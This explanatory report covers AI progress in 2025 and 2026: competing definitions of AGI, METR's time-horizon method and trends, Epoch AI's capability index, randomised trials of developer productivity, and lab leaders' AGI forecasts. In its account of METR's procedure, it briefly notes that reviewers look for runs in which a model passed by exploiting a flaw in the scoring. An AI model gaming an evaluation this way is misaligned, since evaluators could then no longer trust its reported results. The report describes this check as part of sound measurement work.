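# The pace of AI progress in 2025: practitioners' perceptions, hype and expectations of AGI

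## AI in 2025 and the meanings of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. In 2025 several heads of AI companies said it was a few years away or less, while many researchers and engineers thought it was much further away. By December the press was writing about a "hype correction". People in this debate often meant different things by AGI, so their forecasts are hard to compare without background on the systems, the year's events and the competing definitions.

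### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. It learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. When a prediction is wrong during training, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Nobody writes rules of grammar or chemistry into the program. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, and a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT lets people use it through a chat window.

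A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and so uses more computing power on each question. Developers train it on problems whose solutions a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward correct attempts. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in September 2024. In *2025*, a review of the year in language models, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found that every notable laboratory had a reasoning model by December 2025. He quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who attributes most of that year's progress to longer runs of this training on models of about the same size as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, similarly reports that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computing at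 the time of use.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. Willison's working definition is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent, for instance, writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. In January 2025 Willison predicted that agents would not happen. In December he called the prediction half right, because the all-purpose computer assistant of science fiction had not appeared but agents for programming and search had become extraordinarily useful.

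A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. In ARC-AGI, which the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019, a model sees a few examples of coloured squares on a grid and has to complete a new pattern by the same hidden rule. OpenAI's o3 model scored far higher than earlier models, and some researchers saw a breakthrough towards AGI. Others objected, as Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reported. Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, thought the puzzles too odd and specific to measure anything general, and Chollet put the cost at about $30 per task in an efficient setting and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that test scores often overstate how useful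 a system is in practice. The report also calls current systems' abilities "jagged", because the same model can excel on a hard benchmark and fail at something basic.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. The term includes unreleased models, because the public often cannot use a laboratory's best model.

### The year 2025 in dates

- On 20 January DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Investors had assumed that American companies were safely ahead, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $593 billion in market value. Its shares later recovered.
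- On 21 January OpenAI and partners including SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years.
- In February Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent, as the second item in an announcement about a new model. Willison considers it the most impactful event of the year. OpenAI's Codex cloud and Google's Jules followed in May. A programmer can hand either of them a task, leave, and come back to a finished proposal for changing the code.
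- In July reasoning models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. The problems were new, so the models could not have met them in training, and the models worked without tools. Willison did not believe that either company had released the exact model it used.
- On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many of the people who had waited for it.
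- In November Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI declared a "code red" in December to concentrate on its main products, and released GPT-5.2 the same month.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are largely solved, and the leading laboratories have stronger, unreleased models.

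### Definitions of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain and can work wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. The researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it from 2001 as a name for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, in contrast to narrow AI such as a chess program. Companies adopted the term in the 2010s, and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that it then became part of their marketing.

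The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People can observe who does the work, but the definition leaves open which humans are meant, how much counts as "most", and whether manual work such as plumbing is included. Restatements have also weakened it. Fortune (2025) gave OpenAI's public definition as a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better, which excludes manual work and only requires AI to match humans. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles for the company that put less weight on AGI than the charter does, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

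Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies had to agree on a firmer definition. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information on an unpublished 2023 agreement between them. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit threshold as an addition to a performance test similar to the one in OpenAI's charter, and notes that OpenAI expected no annual profit before 2029. Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. The companies then agreed that an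 independent expert panel would verify any such claim, and OpenAI announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. In April 2026 new terms made those payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single threshold with a scale. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks. "Emerging" performance is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's. "Competent" performance reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill in question, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system earns one of these ratings as a general system only if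 it reaches that standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The scale measures potential, so a system doesn't have to be deployed or make money to be rated.

Morris and colleagues used the scale to classify older definitions of AGI. Most fall at "Competent AGI", but OpenAI's charter fits "Exceptional AGI" better, two levels higher. Newspapers treat these definitions as interchangeable. The paper does not specify which tasks a system must be tested on or what share of them it must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google researchers, addresses this problem by proposing a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

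Large surveys of AI researchers mostly avoid the word AGI and ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. An earlier survey had asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) deliberately tightened that wording, replacing "most" with "all" and adding the condition on cost. Because "every task" includes physical work, HLMI requires highly capable robots as well as software.

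Another approach draws on psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The group included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. The ten abilities are: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

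Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting is a choice, and the pass mark is one too. They say that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is much more than having a college degree. They wrote task descriptions with examples instead of a fixed set of questions. This means a company cannot simply train a model on the test, but also that two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

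The newest of these definitions comes from the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. For the spring 2026 round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by people's performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. However, a footnote to the same post describes the question as one about beating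 "top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

| Definition | Human standard | Tasks | Cost or market condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | "Humans", not specified | Most economically valuable work | None |
| Profit threshold, as The Decoder describes it | Humans, not specified | Most commercially valuable work | Returns of about $100 billion for early investors |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | None |
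| HLMI, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | None |
| LEAP, Forecasting Research Institute | Professional at the 90th percentile | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |

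The last column separates definitions that a laboratory could meet in private from those that depend on a market. An unreleased model could count as "Competent AGI", but it could not meet LEAP's definition until someone sold access to it. Some definitions also depend on cost. A system that did every job superbly at ten times a human worker's wage would satisfy the charter's definition but not HLMI or LEAP's.

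### GPT-5 under three definitions

How close GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is to AGI depends heavily on the definition chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues did their own grading and gave it 57 points out of 100, compared with 27 for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
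| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

By this definition GPT-5 is not AGI, though its total is more than double GPT-4's about two years earlier. The breakdown is more informative than the total. GPT-5 has 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 of the remaining 60. It has none for storing new long-term memories, because conversations do not change the model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with 90 points but no memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. Taken literally, that comparison would mean scoring a system by its worst ability, and GPT-5 would get zero, the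 same as GPT-4. The score also applies only to GPT-5's "Auto" mode, in which the product sets how long the model reasons. The slower "thinking" mode might have gained points for reasoning but not for speed.

Morris and colleagues revised their paper on the DeepMind scale in September 2025, a month after GPT-5 came out, and their table still lists "Competent AGI" as not yet achieved by any public system. The paper does not mention GPT-5, and its examples of general systems are mostly from 2023, but since GPT-5 was public, its level can be inferred as 1, "Emerging AGI". A company could truthfully use that label in an advertisement, and a critic could cite the same table as proof that AGI had not arrived.

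In *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, Todd judges that even models newer than GPT-5 clearly did not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Todd takes that definition to mean that an employer would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. Those models could do coding tasks that take a person several hours, but they were still worse than almost everyone at running a project that lasts more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to redo a bathroom.

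Depending on the definition, the same software in the same month scored 57% of AGI, counted as the first level of AGI, or fell clearly short of AGI. Under another definition, it passed easily. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that the language models of that time were already AGI, because they could do an open-ended range of things they had not been trained to do. Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, discussed OpenAI's suggestion that AGI might have arrived. On this view, generality is separate from skill, so the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman ability. Morris and colleagues reply that generality also requires reliability. In their view, a model that can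 attempt any piece of mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general in the sense that matters.

Recht thinks the label "AGI" hardly matters and that people should ask what a given system is good for and what it costs. Todd partly agrees and would rather talk about specific milestones, such as AI that can automate AI research, but still defends drawing the line at human level. Beyond that level, AI could add to the workforce instead of only making workers more productive, with much larger effects on growth and on human control. Calling today's systems AGI would then mislead people, who would see that little had changed and conclude that AGI was never a big deal. This is a good reason to keep the human-level meaning, although it does not settle which humans or which tasks AI should be compared with.

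### Who held which view

Here, "practitioner" means someone who builds, studies or works daily with AI systems. Lab leaders, meaning senior executives of companies that train frontier models, are also practitioners, but their statements appear separately because they also have to raise money and sell products. They seldom define AGI as surveys do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, prefers to talk about a "country of geniuses" in a data centre.

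The other practitioners fall into three groups. Laboratory staff work with unreleased models and may hold shares in the company that makes them. Academic researchers make up a large part of the samples in the HLMI surveys, the source of many of the best-known "expert" dates, which are predictions of when machines will do every task more cheaply than people. Working engineers use AI to write software and tend to judge it by whether the product they pay for saves them time.

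The last two groups in the comparison, superforecasters and the public, are outside the industry. Superforecasters have a record of good predictions but usually no special knowledge of AI, and in LEAP they answer the same questions as the experts. The public knows AI mainly through consumer products, and most people do not know the term AGI. According to Todd, only about 10% of people can say what the letters stand for, and even at the largest AI conference the figure seemed to be about 70%.

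## How fast AI improved in 2025, by measurement and by users' impressions

These groups disagreed about how near AGI was and also about how fast AI was improving, partly because "the pace of progress" can mean three things. It can mean how much better this year's best model scores than last year's on the same tests, how much more work people get done with the newer model, or how much change users notice when they switch from one version to the next.

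AI models' test scores rose quickly in 2025, but their usefulness was much harder to measure, and programmers' own estimates of it proved unreliable. A model can score much higher on a test without becoming more useful to a given person. If its score on a set of programming tasks rises from 40% to 70%, a programmer who still has to check every line may save no time, and someone who uses it to draft emails, which the old version already did well, won't notice a difference.

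### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of test performance over time comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2025 Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. They called this the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with regular updates, sets out the procedure:

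1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a program can check whether the result meets it.
2. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.
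3. The AI model attempts each task six times, inside software that gives it tools and carries out its commands. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. It gives the model's probability of success for each length of task, and it falls as tasks get longer.
5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. The length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

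GPT-5's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. It was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, copied from METR's evaluation. Those two points determine the whole curve, because METR plots success against the logarithm of task length, so that each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. GPT-5's odds fell from 4 to 1 at 25 minutes to 1 to 1 at 137 minutes, about two and a half doublings, so each doubling multiplied the odds by about 0.57. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and 25% of nine-hour tasks.

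People often misread the measure. The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human standard is also lower than it sounds, because METR's professionals see each task for the first time. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, not to an employee who knows the project.

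### The trend through 2025 and 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in one year and about 35 in three. Doubling every four months would multiply it by 8 in one year and 512 in three.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated many of its results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives both sets of 50% horizons, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

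| Model | Released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The best model at the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1, had a horizon of 39 minutes on the original tasks, according to a copy of METR's data published by the research group Epoch AI. Eleven months later, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, 7.4 times as long, which implies a doubling time of just under four months. That calculation uses only two models, and the interval for Opus 4.5 is very wide. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a more cautious estimate in August 2025, before Opus 4.5 came out. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the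 doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For models released since 2023, METR calculated that the time horizon doubled every 165 days with the original tasks and every 131 days with the enlarged set. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, with one version of GPT-4 falling by 57% and GPT-5 rising by 55%. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which would increase the horizon about 17 times in a year instead of 10.

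In 2026 METR's tasks became too easy to measure the newest models reliably. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the figure literally, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. In March METR (2026) corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

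METR then built a harder test with much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the first results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article that draws on reporting by The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is equivalent to tenfold growth in a year. A 40-hour week is about eight times the roughly five hours METR had measured for Opus 4.5 a year earlier, which fits a doubling time of around four months, although the tasks have changed.

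### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for comparing models only for a short time, because weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers both weak and strong models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They developed it with funding from Google DeepMind and with some of its researchers.

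The method gives every model one number, its capability *C*. Every benchmark gets two numbers: a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A much weaker model should score almost 0%, and a much stronger one almost 100%. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores, for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models took both benchmarks. Chess ratings similarly make it possible to compare players who have never played each other. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The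 zero point is arbitrary, so only differences in points are meaningful.

On this scale, progress became faster in 2024. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that a line with one bend fitted the best models' scores better than a straight line. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before the bend and 15 after it. Epoch AI's best guess for the date of the bend was April 2024, but the 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. In a later analysis, with data from September 2026, Epoch AI treated reasoning models separately and found a rise of 14 points a year for them and 6 for earlier kinds of model.

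These results are compatible with AI improving no faster in 2025 than in 2024. In the September 2026 data, the best score was about 126 at the end of 2023, 143 at the end of 2024 and 155 at the end of 2025. The gain was about 16 points in 2024 and 12 in 2025. It was larger in 2024 because the first reasoning models brought a jump late that year as well as a steeper trend. The estimate for 2023 is uncertain enough that the two gains might have been equal.

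Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The exception was WeirdML, a programming benchmark that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

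Ho and colleagues also hoped that the index would show whether AI was speeding up AI research. In simulations, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

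### Why a rise from 2% to 4% can be large

The formula behind the ECI also helps in reading ordinary news about benchmark scores. Rearranged, it becomes

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *a*(*C* − *D*).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On any one benchmark, *a* and *D* are fixed, so equal gains in capability produce equal gains in log-odds but not in percentage points.

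| Change in score | Percentage points gained | Odds of success, before and after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 1 to 49, then 1 to 24 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 1 to 9, then 1 to 4 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1 to 9, then 1 to 7.3 | 0.20 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore close in size to one from 10% to 20%, and about three and a half times as large as one from 10% to 12%. A rise from 96% to 98% is a gain of 0.71, the same as from 2% to 4%. Measured only in percentage points, progress on a hard benchmark will look slow at first, very fast in the middle, and slow again at the end, even if capability rises steadily.

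On a 50-question test, a rise from 2% to 4% is one more correct answer, which could easily be luck. Doubling a very low score is meaningful only if the test is large or the model takes it many times.

### Limits of the two measures

METR's time horizon for any single model is much less reliable than the overall trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is plausible for long tasks. METR's enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but professionals had completed timed runs of only five, and the times for the other 26 were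 estimates.

Equal multiples of the time horizon also may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and the best models passed 30 minutes in late 2024. By this reasoning, some of the growth before 2025 was easier than it looks on METR's chart, and the growth during 2025, from 39 minutes to about five hours, was a larger improvement than the same multiple earlier.

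A more serious problem is that both measures mostly use tasks that a computer can mark. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, works best on these tasks. Models may therefore improve faster on them than on work whose correctness nobody can judge quickly. METR itself found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Its November 2026 test included some work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models had to design new evaluations for METR, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

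The ECI has other weaknesses. A single number cannot show that a model is excellent at mathematics but poor at remembering, as Hendrycks and colleagues found GPT-5 to be. Ho and colleagues concede that developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without improving it more generally, and that scores depend on how testers run the model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November on a test of six models with tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

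Naam, a critic of long-range AI forecasts, sees a similar gap inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI with time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are a good reason not to read "a week-long task" on METR's chart as a week of an employee's ordinary work. They do not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, since the companies' work is different from those tasks and the extrapolated horizons are projections.

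### What users noticed from one model to the next

GPT-5 led both measures when it came out in August 2025, yet it disappointed many people. Their disappointment makes more sense given the recent models they were comparing it with. On the ECI, GPT-5 is about 24 points above the original GPT-4 but only 3 above o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Its 50% time horizon was 25% longer than that of the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4. The 80% time horizon, which is more relevant to people who delegate only work that will probably succeed, rose from 20 minutes to just 25.

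Frequent releases split a large annual gain into small steps. According to Epoch AI's data, seven models in turn set a new record on the ECI during 2025, gaining less than 2 points each on average. Someone who tried every one of them might never have seen a striking improvement, even though the best model of December 2025 scored 12 points higher than the best model of December 2024. In August 2025, Greenblatt judged that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

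People's impressions of progress also depended on what they used AI for. Someone whose questions GPT-4 already answered correctly couldn't tell from the answers how much better later models were. Programmers often wanted to hand over tasks just beyond what the models could do, so they readily noticed when coding agents became able to finish them. This helps explain why Willison thought Claude Code was the most important release of the year. Impressions also varied with whether people used a free or a paid model.

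### METR's trial with experienced developers

None of this shows whether AI saved anyone time, which METR tested directly in a randomised controlled trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, July 2025) reports the results. Between February and June, METR paid sixteen open-source developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks in mature projects that they had known for five years on average.

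The developers chose the tasks, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. People normally use AI where they expect it to help, so without random assignment, comparing work done with and without it would confuse the tool's effect with differences between the tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

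Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI actually made the tasks take 19% longer. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been very small, but the 20% reduction the developers perceived is far outside the interval.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, including the size of the projects, their high quality standards and the developers' previous experience with AI tools. The setting was hard for AI because people who know a large project well can work quickly without help, and a model that lacks their knowledge is likely to make suggestions they then have to correct. A beginner, or someone starting a new program, might have had a different result.

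The trial's finding about self-reports applies more widely than its finding of a slowdown. Experienced professionals judged work they had just done themselves, and on average they were wrong about both the direction and the size of AI's effect on their speed. Programmers' reports in 2025 that AI had made them 20% faster were therefore weak evidence of a speedup, though they weren't evidence of a slowdown either. The trial shows that such impressions can be wrong by about 40 percentage points, but not that they always are.

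The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it did not measure the effect of later ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and by November the best model's was about five times as long. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant found a slowdown believable for the models of a few months earlier, but much less so for newer ones such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. The participant warned that it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later. The same participant had kept some tasks out of the trial because they seemed too important or too daunting to risk having to do them without AI. Developers withholding tasks became a much bigger problem when METR tried to repeat the experiment.

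### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
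|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates are speed-ups, but both intervals include zero. The larger problem is that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

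Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and doesn't affect the other five. The average saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks AI speeds up, the average saving on the remaining seven is only 14%. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound. It also concluded that developers were likely to be faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

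It is harder to tell which way other problems skewed the results. Some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and could not say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks for which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Some said the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests and how much documentation it included, depended on whether they could use AI, so the times being compared were not always for equivalent work.

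Surveys avoid these difficulties but depend on the same kind of self-report that failed in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their speed and, separately, the value of their work. The two can differ because someone may use AI to build an attractive chart in a tenth of the time, but the chart may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

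Looking back, respondents put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI that month. The difference suggests caution, although the two results could both be right because the groups and their tasks differ. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR was able to check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, most of whom presumably knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered.

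In November 2026 METR piloted a design that removes developers' choice of task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight working hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, nobody had reason to refuse to take part to avoid working without it. But this also means the pilot measures how much more useful one model is than another on one task, not how much time AI saves compared with working without it.

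## What people working in AI expected

At the end of 2025, the people who built and studied AI still disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive, even though they had access to the same test scores. Several lab leaders expected it before 2030, while the forecast from the best-known survey of AI researchers was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. The gap came partly from disagreement about the technology and partly from how the questions were worded.

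### Dates named by lab leaders

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the dates predicted by three lab leaders with the results of the LEAP survey. In March 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave reporters a later estimate of five to ten years.

| Lab leader | When | Date named | What would exist by then |
|---|---|---|---|
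| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | End of 2025 | AI more intelligent than any single person |
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | 2030 | AI more intelligent than all people combined |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" |
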